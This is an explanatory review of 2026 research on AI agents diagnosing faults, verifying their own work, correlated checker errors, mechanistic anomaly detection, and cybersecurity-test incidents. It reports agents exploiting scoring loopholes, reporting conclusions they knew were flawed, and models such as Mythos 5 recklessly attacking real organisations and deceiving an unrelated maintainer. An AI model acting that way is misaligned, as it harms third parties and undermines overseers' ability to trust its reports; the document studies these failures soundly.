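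The best of eleven models correctly diagnosed 78% of the faults in the shop and 68% of those in the ticket site. The eleven models averaged 59% and 49%. GPT-5 diagnosed the fault correctly but gave incomplete evidence in 33.1% of all shop cases and 29.4% of all ticket-site cases. Because GPT-5 was right in at most 78% and 68% of cases, these make up more than two-fifths of its correct diagnoses in each system.

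An experienced engineer may also save time by recognizing a familiar fault and skipping some checks. But an agent's correct guess, whether lucky or well informed, can look the same as a wrong guess based on equally thin evidence. Someone deciding whether to restart a database needs to know whether the guess is right, and the skipped checks are often the ones needed to find out.

Wang and colleagues also ran one model, GLM-5.1, in different harnesses. Its accuracy changed little, but the completeness of its evidence and the cost of its investigations varied widely. The accuracy result contrasts with Huang and colleagues' results, possibly because Cloud-OpsBench supplies ready-made diagnostic tools, while an agent working on OpenRCA has to find its evidence in large files, so the harness has more to do.

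In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents understood how a fault had spread. They worked out the route that each of 500 faults took through a ticket-booking system, then compared it with the route the agents reported. The agents were ten combinations of model and harness, which carried out 5,000 investigations in total.

Nine harnesses running Qwen 3.5 Plus found the faulty service in 42.6% to 79.6% of cases. The four general-purpose agents all scored higher than the five built for root cause analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.0% in ThinkDepth.ai, a research agent, compared with 79.2% for Qwen. These scores are not comparable with those on OpenRCA, because the agents had to name only the faulty service, while many OpenRCA questions also require the type of fault or the time it began.

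The agents were much worse at reconstructing the route. Lu and colleagues scored each reported set of links from 0 to 1, where 1 means the agent listed every true link and no false ones. Even when the agents found the right service, no combination averaged more than 0.67. Replacing Qwen with Sonnet raised accuracy by nearly 11 percentage points but left this score almost unchanged. An engineer who relied on the reported route might repair the right service and still misjudge which other services the fault affected.

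Most agents also did worse when the fault was more steps from the alarm. Claude Code running Qwen found 89.5% of the faults two steps away but only 57.1% of those five steps away. ThinkDepth.ai running Sonnet did not show this decline.

### Unread and misread evidence

Lu and colleagues examined all 154 cases in which ThinkDepth.ai blamed the wrong service. Qwen mostly failed to collect evidence. In 63.5% of its failures, it never made the necessary check of a named component's resources, such as memory or processor, and in 51.9% it never compared the incident with a healthy period.

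Sonnet searched more widely but misread what a measurement meant in 86% of its failures, for example by confusing the service that made a call with the one that received it. Both models sometimes took a lack of data from a service as a sign that it was healthy, although a crashed service may report nothing. Failed investigations took more steps than successful ones, so the agents were not simply giving up too soon.

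The researchers used this list of failures to design DiagGuard, an addition to existing agents that works without access to the correct cause. Before the agent's first query, DiagGuard surveys the available data and shows the agent what it could search. It also gives the agent a list of checks at the start. Before the agent commits to an answer, DiagGuard prompts it to reconcile the answer with the evidence.

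DiagGuard improved accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across all 14 combinations of data, model and harness that Lu and colleagues tried. The largest gain was for a very weak agent, whose accuracy rose from 3.5% to 38.6%, while ThinkDepth.ai gained between 3.5 and 9 points. DiagGuard reduced several kinds of omission, but it did not significantly reduce the misreading of measurements, which occurred in 11.8% of investigations without it and 13.6% with it. An agent instructed to look at a measurement may still not know what it means.

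The same study shows how much an agent's answer can vary between runs. Without DiagGuard, ThinkDepth.ai running a model called Doubao was right 43.5% of the time on 400 incidents. When the researchers ran it five times on each incident, at least one answer was right for 62.3% of them. The data therefore often contained enough information for the agent to reach the right answer on another attempt. But an engineer handling a real incident doesn't already know the cause, so they can't check the five answers against it to pick the right one.

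### Reasoning gaps and data ambiguity

A wrong diagnosis can mean that the agent reasoned badly or that the data did not contain the answer. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tried to distinguish these two causes. Their GPT-5.2 agent diagnosed 70 faults from OpenRCA, all in an online shop. A second agent, using the same model, then received the correct answers and tried to build a chain of evidence to each one.

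If the evidence was there and the first agent had still gone wrong, they counted a reasoning gap. If the second agent could find no signal in any source it could reach, they counted data ambiguity. They judged the component, the reason for the fault and the time it began separately:

| Part of the diagnosis | Correct | Reasoning gap | Data ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
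| Reason | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Start time | 31 | 38 | 1 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 10 |

By this count, 92% of the errors were reasoning gaps. In one of them, a shipping service was reading huge amounts of data from disk. The agent noted the "very large" reads but dismissed the service because its trouble had started later than another's. It blamed the checkout service instead, though the shipping service had read about 155 times as much data. The extracted data included the shipping service's figures, but the agent described them only in words and never compared them with the checkout service's.

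Eight of the ten ambiguities concerned the reason for the fault. In one case, the cart service's network connection had to resend packets of data. The agent's evidence contained 253 anomalous readings for that service, but none recorded resent packets, so they showed that the service was in trouble but not why.

When two causes fit the available readings equally well, a human expert can't tell them apart either and can only choose the one that is generally more common.

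More data might help, and sometimes the system has already recorded it. In the cart example, the monitoring counted resent packets, but the pipeline's detection step applied one threshold to all the machines, and the counts on those running the cart service did not cross it. The detection step therefore caused some of the ambiguity by leaving these counts out of the extracted evidence. A person who had only that evidence could not have determined the cause, but might have done so with access to the original files.

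The 92% probably overstates how many errors better reasoning could have prevented. Someone who already knows the answer can often find evidence that fits it, even if that evidence would not have singled it out beforehand. Gopal and Krishnan therefore describe their count of ambiguities as a lower bound. Two engineers checked a sample of 30 classifications and mostly agreed, but they had also seen the answers. One engineer confirmed all nine of the ambiguities they felt able to judge, and the other confirmed five of eight.

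Huang and colleagues sampled cases that OpsHarness had failed to diagnose because the telemetry was too tangled to show a pattern. They report that more than 75% of these cases could not be diagnosed by human operators either. Those were the hardest cases, so the figure does not show how people compare with agents on ordinary faults.

Reasoning gaps are at least partly repairable. Gopal and Krishnan had a model extract rules from its analyses of the 70 cases, such as which combination of readings points to a disk problem rather than a processor problem. When tested on a second installation of the same shop, the rules raised the share of fully correct answers from 14.1% to 35.9%. Rules that the model wrote from only the names of the faults and measurements raised it to 19.2%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from studying diagnosed cases.

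General advice about how to reason did less well. The agent normally followed a fixed five-step procedure, and removing it raised the number of correct answers on the second installation from 11 to 22 out of 78, though the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They suspect that a rule to favour the earliest anomaly misled the agent. The rule is reasonable for tracing a chain of failures, but each question covered a 30-minute window, and the benchmark's creators often injected faults closer together than that. The earliest anomaly could easily have been left over from the previous fault.

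### Beyond a fixed list of faults

Tests with injected faults make diagnosis easier because the true cause is always on the list of possible answers. Wang and colleagues give their agents the names of the permitted components and fault types. The OpenRCA shop has 56 components and 15 types of fault, or 840 combinations. Its questions also include the number of faults that occurred, and Riddell and colleagues used only one fault at a time.

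A high score therefore shows that an agent can choose well among known causes, but it is little evidence that the agent would notice if none of the listed causes were right.

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list with real incidents, taken from reports that engineers published about failures at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub. A language model reads a description of an incident, with any sentences that revealed the answer removed, and must state the cause and a remedy in its own words.

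This test is closer to real diagnosis in some ways but further from it in others. The model reads an engineer's account, so a person has already chosen which observations to mention. The answer key is also the engineers' conclusion rather than a known, injected fault, so a model that found the real cause would lose marks if the engineers had misdiagnosed the incident.

Outside cloud software, *BaseCamp* (Bandara, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies agents to DNA sequencing. A sequencing pipeline checks the quality of the raw data, matches the fragments of DNA to a reference genome, lists the differences and looks up what they might mean. Established programs still do all of this computing. The agents choose the settings, interpret the quality reports and decide which results an expert should see, and a bioinformatician can overrule them at each stage.

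One of the agents compares results across stages. Bandara and colleagues report that it finds samples that pass every individual check but make no sense as a whole, and that software that only monitors whether each step ran correctly misses them. For example, a hypothetical sample from a patient recorded as male might have clean data and match the reference genome well, yet contain no Y chromosome. Someone may have swapped two tubes or entered the wrong sex, or the patient may have a rare genetic condition. Sequencing the same tube again would give the same result in all three cases. A fresh sample from the patient would reveal a swap, because it would contain a Y chromosome, but telling a clerical error from a rare condition would take the patient's medical records or a further examination.

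## Can an AI system recognise and interpret errors in its own work?

In most of those tests, the agents diagnosed faults that researchers had planted in software the agents had not written. An agent that builds or runs a pipeline also has to find its own mistakes, and it may check for a mistake using the same assumption that caused it.

Suppose an agent writes the conversion code for the mountain station and wrongly believes that the data logger reports Fahrenheit. It tests the code by entering 41, gets 5 °C and concludes that the conversion works. The arithmetic is right, but the test relies on the same false belief as the code. When the logger reports a correct reading of 5 °C, the code converts it to −15 °C. Because the passed test seems to rule out a software fault, the agent is more likely to blame the sensor or the weather. An engineer who compared the output with a thermometer on the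 tower would find the error at once.

*VerifierBench* (2026), which measures how well agents write programs to check solutions, found that the programs often rejected valid solutions because the agents had added requirements that the task did not contain. Some agents had tested their programs only on solutions that met those extra requirements, so the tests passed. The study looked closely only at selected failures, so it shows how the mistake happens but not how often.

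### Checkers with shared blind spots

A common remedy is to have a second model check the first one's work. Suppose the first model gets 5% of its results wrong and the checker misses 10% of those errors. Then 0.5% of all results are wrong and undetected. If the checker shares the first model's blind spots and misses 60% of its errors, the figure rises to 3%.

A checker may catch nine out of ten errors that engineers plant at random and still miss most of the errors made by the model it checks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore argues that engineers should test a checker on errors from the model it will check. Running the checker repeatedly may not help either. Three runs would leave only 22% of errors undetected if each run had an independent 60% chance of missing each error, but they would still leave 60% undetected if the checker missed the same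 errors every time.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, relate this problem to a correlation that researchers can measure. Two models judge the same set of false claims, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each wrongly accepts. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. With p₁ = 5% and p₂ = 10%, uncorrelated mistakes give 0.5%, and a correlation of about 0.38 gives 3%. The most it can be is 5%, when the second model accepts every false claim that the first one does.

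Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation for 15 downloadable models, using five collections of true and false claims. It averaged 0.25 for the models' written answers. At that level, the second model in the example would miss about 43% of the first one's errors. The figure could be higher when one model checks another's work, because these models only judged claims that someone else had written.

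Choosing a checker from a different family of models did little to reduce shared errors. The researchers tested this with probes, which read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so knowing a checker's family does little to predict how many errors it will share with the model it checks.

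Different models' errors overlap in other kinds of work too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the most overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer. When two models in that study were both wrong, they agreed about 60% of the time, according to a summary in *Pramana* (2026). Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

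*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors weaken majority voting. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting did not always select the correct answer.

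*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but the comparison is only rough because the human figures come from different questions, and an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasts err in the same direction.

Engineers can detect some errors that models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that it is greater. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and look like correct ones. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and in six of those they also both accept the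 true one. The test will detect six shared errors and miss four. It detects fewer as models become more consistent, even if they are no more accurate.

### Accepting a false result

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tests whether agents notice when an experiment has given a false result. It turns 30 neuroscience papers into step-by-step investigations. An agent chooses a subtopic, proposes a study and reads a description of the result. It then decides whether to repeat the study, move to another subtopic or draw a conclusion. The software sometimes replaced the real result with a plausible one that contradicted the paper, and Cui could set how often this happened. The agents ran on o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since superseded.

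Cui first showed the models the false results in isolation and asked whether each was scientifically valid. Many models were right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. During the full investigation, Cui counted a false result as detected if the agent immediately chose to repeat the study. The detection rate sometimes fell below 50%. Cui attributes this to agents becoming less sceptical when they have to keep track of a long investigation.

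Long tasks may make agents worse at recognising false results, but choosing to repeat a study is different from judging whether a statement is true. Repeating is one of three possible actions and delays the investigation, so an agent might doubt a result and still move on. Cui also found that agents repeated studies far less often after true results than after false ones. Suppose an agent repeats 30% of studies with false results and 2% of those with true ones. It detects only 30% of the false results, but if half of all results were false, treating each decision to repeat as a verdict of "false" and each decision not to as "true" would be right 64% of the time. That would be better than the agents' near-chance judgements of statements in isolation. Some false results may also have been impossible to recognise from a description alone. The test shows that agents accepted many false results,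 but it is weaker evidence that long tasks made them worse at recognising them.

*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes more obvious failures from real projects. In the AGON system, some agents carry out research and others criticise it, using a different model where possible. In a robotics project, a trained controller never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, but the system reported every attempt as completed normally. The agents also treated videos from robotics experiments as normal when they showed grippers closing on empty air.

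In another case, a programming error reversed the reward in a search algorithm, so the algorithm pursued the worst option at every step. When asked why performance was poor, the AI system attributed it to the algorithm's tendency to explore unpromising options. It had not checked the reward values, which would have revealed the error. In the robotics case the system failed to detect a problem, whereas here it misinterpreted a known one. Sun and colleagues give examples of these failures but do not report how often they occur, and they expect better models to overcome some of them.

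An agent can also produce a plausible answer that its data cannot support. *Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) tested CMBAgent, an astrophysics research system, with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model. On 14 calculations with known answers, the system averaged 0.85 out of 1 when it could consult the main software's documentation and 0.15 when it could not. Without the documentation, about 47% of its attempts used mostly correct settings and ran without failing but gave the wrong answer. Even with the documentation, it usually got one calculation wrong by a factor of about 100,000 because it left out an option.

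Rawat and Flek also asked the system to estimate two properties of the universe from supernova data, one of which was the Hubble constant, the present rate of expansion. These data cannot determine the Hubble constant unless something else fixes the supernovae's true brightness. The system followed the request for both numbers and reported a value for the constant as a measurement, without the warning a careful astronomer would have given. According to Rawat and Flek, the value only reflected the range that the system had allowed.

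Comparing repeated runs can expose some of these errors. On another task, five runs estimated the mass of the dark matter around the same galaxy, and the largest estimate was nearly 800 times the smallest. No run's output included a warning that its estimate was unreliable. Agreement between runs is less informative, because all four completed supernova runs made the same mistake about the Hubble constant.

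### Evidence gathered but not used

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues examined what agents do with the evidence they collect. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, from simulating molecules to identifying the substances in a solution. Newer models have since replaced all three.

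The researchers labelled each step in the records, such as forming a hypothesis, testing it or updating a belief, and mapped which steps drew on earlier ones. In 68% of the records, an agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 71%, it never updated a belief. In 26%, it revised a belief because evidence had refuted it, and in only 7%, it tested a hypothesis in several independent ways.

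The 26% is a share of all records, including those in which no evidence contradicted the agent, and an agent whose first idea is right has nothing to revise. Unused evidence was most common in routine computing tasks, at 82%, but many results in those tasks need no response. The 60% rate in tasks that depended on testing hypotheses is more worrying. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, also did the labelling, so it helped judge its own reasoning as well as that of the other two.

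Ríos-García and colleagues attribute little of the variation in success to the harness, the software around the model. They compared only two fairly simple harnesses, and neither learned from past cases as OpsHarness did, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with the large effect of harnesses on diagnosing cloud faults. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) saw signs of similar weaknesses in *FIRE-Bench*, where they asked agents to rediscover published findings about machine learning. The agents, running on older models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, failed mainly in planning experiments and drawing conclusions, not in writing or running code.

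An agent can also find a serious problem and still report success. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each agent planned a study, carried it out, wrote a report and reviewed its own work. In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a critical problem in its review but reported its conclusion unchanged.

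In one run, the task was to predict how much heating and cooling a building would need. The agent reported that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. But the neural network explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, so beating it meant little. The agent recognised this in its review and called the headline finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or compared the simple model with a basic forecast, but it did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

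This agent had detected and correctly interpreted the problem, but nothing required it to change the report. Fei and colleagues suggest that software could block a report until the agent corrects either the result or the claim. That would not help when an agent never thinks of an alternative explanation, because its records would contain no warning for the software to act on.

The 82.5% figure is less certain than it looks. Another AI agent labelled the 800 runs, following rules that human experts helped develop. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, the agent found about 81% of the failures the experts found, and about 85% of the failures it reported matched theirs. Fei and colleagues are less confident in the group of labels that includes the one behind the 82.5%, because those labels depend more on judgement. The study also has no comparison with human authors, who sometimes mention a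 serious weakness near the end of a paper without changing the headline claim.

### Asking for a second look

If an agent can find flaws in its work, asking it to reconsider might be enough to get it to correct them. In the telescope test described earlier, asking helped Claude Opus 4.7 but had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Results from November 2026 are also mixed.

Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, asked 13 models to choose between designs for a computer system with the help of a simulator. The researchers had altered the simulator so that some of its predictions were wrong. In half of the 58 problems, the design it ranked first was still the best one, and in the other half the error put a worse design first. A model therefore had to notice the error and work out whether it mattered. A model that always followed the simulator would score 50%.

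GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did almost as well with the faulty simulator as with a correct one. Most of the other models did much worse with the faulty one. GPT-6 Sol, for example, chose correctly in about 95% of the problems where the recommendation was sound but only 37% of those where it was not. The two best models' results are good evidence that some current systems can interpret an error in their tools, at least when they can read the simulator's code.

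Hwang and colleagues then asked each model to review its choice and name any simulator flaw that mattered, without giving it new evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices but changed 10 right ones to wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and changed 15 to wrong, so the review barely improved its score. An operator who saw only the corrected answers would overestimate the benefit.

The mistakes that stronger models still make may also be harder for them to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did. A weaker model can still leave more errors in the work. If it makes 100 errors and corrects 30, 70 remain, while a stronger model that makes 20 and corrects four leaves 16. But those 16 are probably the errors that the same model is least likely to find in another review.

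### Agents that caught their operator's mistakes

Some agents report faults without being told to look for them. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a system in which agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 spend up to an hour on a research problem and a separate program scores the result. Two agents reported that a checking program the operator supplied crashed because it contained unfilled placeholders, and they worked around it. A third noticed that two files in a set of test problems were identical. A fourth found that a mathematical routine the operator recommended gave invalid values at a point that mattered for the problem, and documented a fix.

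These examples show that agents can question the setup they work in, which counts against the claim that they accept whatever they receive. However, Ganesan doesn't give a rate, and nobody knows how many faults the agents missed. The agents also hadn't made these mistakes themselves, and a crash is easier to notice than a plausible wrong number.

The same agents exploited weaknesses in the scoring four times. In a contest to build the smallest model that could add numbers, agents in one session reduced the parameter count to one by writing four other parameters into the program as constants, which the scorer did not count. The agents mentioned this loophole when asked about risks for reviewers. In another case, an agent wrote in its notebook that it planned to submit a type of astronomical signal for which the scorer did not cap points. The operator could therefore have found two of the four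 problems by reading the agents' notes.

Ganesan also ran the system three times without human help after launch. One agent chose a problem and wrote the scoring program, another tried to trick that program into accepting invalid solutions, and a third checked the final result without seeing the program. In one run, the score's direction was wrong, so better solutions did not rank higher, and none of the checks caught this. The checks had tested whether the program accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked the valid ones correctly.

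Ganesan had once made the same mistake when setting up a task by hand, but cancelled the run before any agent began work. The planned remedy is to test the direction of the score on solutions of known quality. This would help because it brings in information that the scoring program does not control.

### Evidence from outside

Giving a checker the source document can help more than using a stronger checker. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared language models that judged answers with and without the source document. Each score averages a judge's accuracy on good answers and its accuracy on bad ones, so guessing scores 0.5. Without the document, no judge scored above 0.587, and stronger models scored hardly any higher than weaker ones. With the document, the lowest score was 0.775.

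In formal proof, a simple program called a proof checker can settle whether an argument is valid by testing every step against fixed rules of logic. The checker does not rely on the judgment of the model that wrote the proof, so it rejects an invalid step however plausible it looks. The model can keep trying after many mistakes, and its error rate mainly affects the time and cost of finding a proof.

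A proof checker cannot tell whether a theorem is the one people wanted to prove. *Grading the Graders* (2026) argues that stronger checks only move the blind spot to the statement of the theorem. Suppose an agent has to prove that a scheduling program never assigns two jobs to the same machine at once. If its formal statement covers only schedules with a single job, the proof can be flawless without ruling out a conflict between two jobs. Someone therefore has to compare the statement with the original purpose.

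For a similar reason, a proof cannot rule out many pipeline errors. It could show that the mountain station's code converts every number from Fahrenheit to Celsius correctly. But to find out whether the logger sends Fahrenheit, the agent would have to read the manual or compare the logger's readings with those of another thermometer.

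## What can be concluded when an AI model behaves unexpectedly?

If a temperature logger sends the wrong units, people can catch the error with a second thermometer. They often can't check an advanced AI model this way, because the model may be their only source for the answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection, a proposed remedy, flags answers that a model produced for unusual internal reasons, even if the answers look normal and nobody fully understands how the model works.

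### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to reveal what it knows. In Christiano's example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The model would predict the same picture of the diamond whether it expected the diamond to stay where it is or expected a thief to tamper with the cameras or leave a fake.

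The proposed procedure starts with many cases in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was in the vault. Researchers look in the model's internal calculations for an explanation of why it predicted the diamond's picture in those cases. Roughly, the explanation might be that the diamond stays put and keeps reflecting light into the cameras. For each new case, they test whether this explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The normal explanation fails, so the method raises an alarm even if nobody listed fakes as a possibility.

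In mathematical terms, f(x) is a number that describes the model's output for a case x, such as whether the predicted picture shows the diamond, and E[f] is its average over the trusted cases. For a new case x*, the method asks how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the ordinary variation in f. An ordinary detector asks whether x* itself is odd. This one asks whether the model handled x* in an odd way.

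The proposal depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC did not yet have in 2022. Christiano also thought there was a good chance that nobody could find the necessary explanations for real models.

Even a perfect anomaly detector could identify only that a model's behavior had unusual reasons, not whether those reasons were harmful. ARC notes that a model may process a harmless case anomalously. Suppose a diamond is normally safe because it stays put. If a guard lifts it to dust the shelf and then puts it back, that explanation fails, but the diamond is still safe. A model can also do harm for its normal reasons. If a few of the trusted cases contained unnoticed fakes, the explanation of "normal" may cover fakes too. A model that always pursues its task too stubbornly may also do serious damage one day without any change in how it works.

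The method would be most useful against a model that behaves well in training for one reason and badly in use for another. Christiano's example is a model that predicts accurately only until it has a chance to pursue a different goal. An alarm at that point would let people shut the model down and retrain it, though he adds that even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic in some situations.

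### Models with known quirks

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a simpler form of the idea, looking for statistical outliers in a model's internal activity rather than for explanations. They trained two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob.

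The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-type names. Johnston and colleagues then tested them on hard questions with 12 new names of each type. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by identifying the name. Adding names made detection harder on most kinds of question.

One detector calculated the average internal activity for the trusted questions and measured how far each new case was from it, allowing for the normal spread. Others estimated how much each part of the model had influenced the answer. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random Bob-type case as more anomalous than a random Alice-type case, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. These are averages over the detectors:

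| Type of question | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Both models had learned the quirk for populations and sentiment, so there was something to detect. By accident, the correct answers to the population questions were "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones. This flaw made even normal answers look unusual and may have contributed to Llama's low score, but it doesn't explain the failures on sentiment.

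Averaged over all types of question, the best detector that learned only from trusted examples scored 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Even at 0.85, a threshold that flagged 1% of normal answers would catch only about a fifth of the anomalous ones, assuming that anomaly scores for both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread. Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test cases scored higher, at 0.94 and 0.79, but this approach requires collecting examples of the bad behaviour first.

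The detectors worked about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer. On Mistral, for example, the distance method scored 0.83 when the two rules agreed and 0.79 when they disagreed. This is what mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to do, but it means an alarm alone does not show that an answer is wrong.

Several methods also struggled with the same questions. Across the tests, the distance method's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of another method that used the same internal activity, so running both would add little. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake but are not ready for high-stakes work. The models were small and the quirks artificial, and the results may not carry over to stronger models.

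### Mistake, recklessness or malice

Johnston and colleagues knew which cases were anomalous and why, but investigators of several incidents in 2026 had no such information to check their conclusions against. On 28 July, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents in a routine cybersecurity test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. Two days later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed similar events in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth incident in August.

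In Anthropic's tests, a model had to find a secret piece of information in the computers of a fictional company. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. In both cases, the models ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

A model might have honestly mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It might have suspected that they were real and carried on anyway, which would be reckless. Or it might have wanted to do harm. All three could produce the same actions. The remedies differ, because clearer information could prevent an honest mistake but would not stop a model that wanted to do harm.

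In July, Anthropic favoured the first explanation, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from the models' own statements. Its researchers had since run experiments. They stopped the record of an incident at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen and let it continue, repeating this many times. The table gives the share of these replays in which the model carried on:

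| Model | Change to the record | Carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the system was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | Replaced a real company's name with a fictional one | 100% |
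| Internal research model | Inserted into its reasoning that the company was real | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a forceful instruction not to access the system | 0% |

The models' rates cannot be compared, because the researchers measured different actions at different points. The figures for Opus 4.7, for instance, include replays in which it only read pages or data.

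If Mythos 5 had been honestly mistaken, signs that the systems were real should have made it attack less often. These signs raised the share of replays in which it wrote, just before it committed to its plan, that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead about as often as before, which is the best evidence that it was reckless. It stopped only when the text left no doubt that the systems were real, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

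Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without its context. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems, whereas the original run had clearly recognised signs of reality in only about 1% of its steps. The model could therefore recognise the signs, but the gap overstates its bias because the researchers asked the copies directly whether each item was real. The original run had also been told at the start that there was no internet, and by Bayes' rule a strong prior belief can justify interpreting the same evidence differently. The edited replays are more informative because they kept the earlier context and changed only the evidence.

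The internal research model seems to have acted more out of mistaken belief, though not entirely innocently. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a replica. It treated 31% of the evidence from that period as signs of a real system, while a separate copy of the model treated 66% that way. In the original run it stopped as soon as it recognised a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. Anthropic could not tell whether it would have stopped soon anyway or carried on indefinitely.

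Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company had agreed to take part, because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's and the test network could reach it. Evidence about permission therefore made a difference, while more evidence that the company was real did not. When researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that it had none, so it would have found the error by asking itself the same question.

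Mythos 5 was also less likely to stop if it had already continued past a reminder of which systems were part of the task. It stopped at once in 90% of replays when researchers gave the reminder immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two models.

Anthropic found little evidence of malice. In the records of its four incidents, no model pursued a goal beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide its actions. When researchers told the internal model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target. A model that wanted to do harm would have had no reason to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, involved in the fourth incident, tried eight times to give up, but the command to quit did not work.

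### What Mythos 5 believed

The experiments show which information changed the models' actions, but not exactly what Mythos 5 believed. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described their question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. It may have been holding something back, or the wording may have prompted a different answer. When it said there was some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time.

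Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the tool's output suggested that the surroundings were real. This could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down, but the tool's output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic's researchers also disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

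AISI's incident also involved Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious one, it tried to deceive a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. As of August, AISI was still unsure at what point the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

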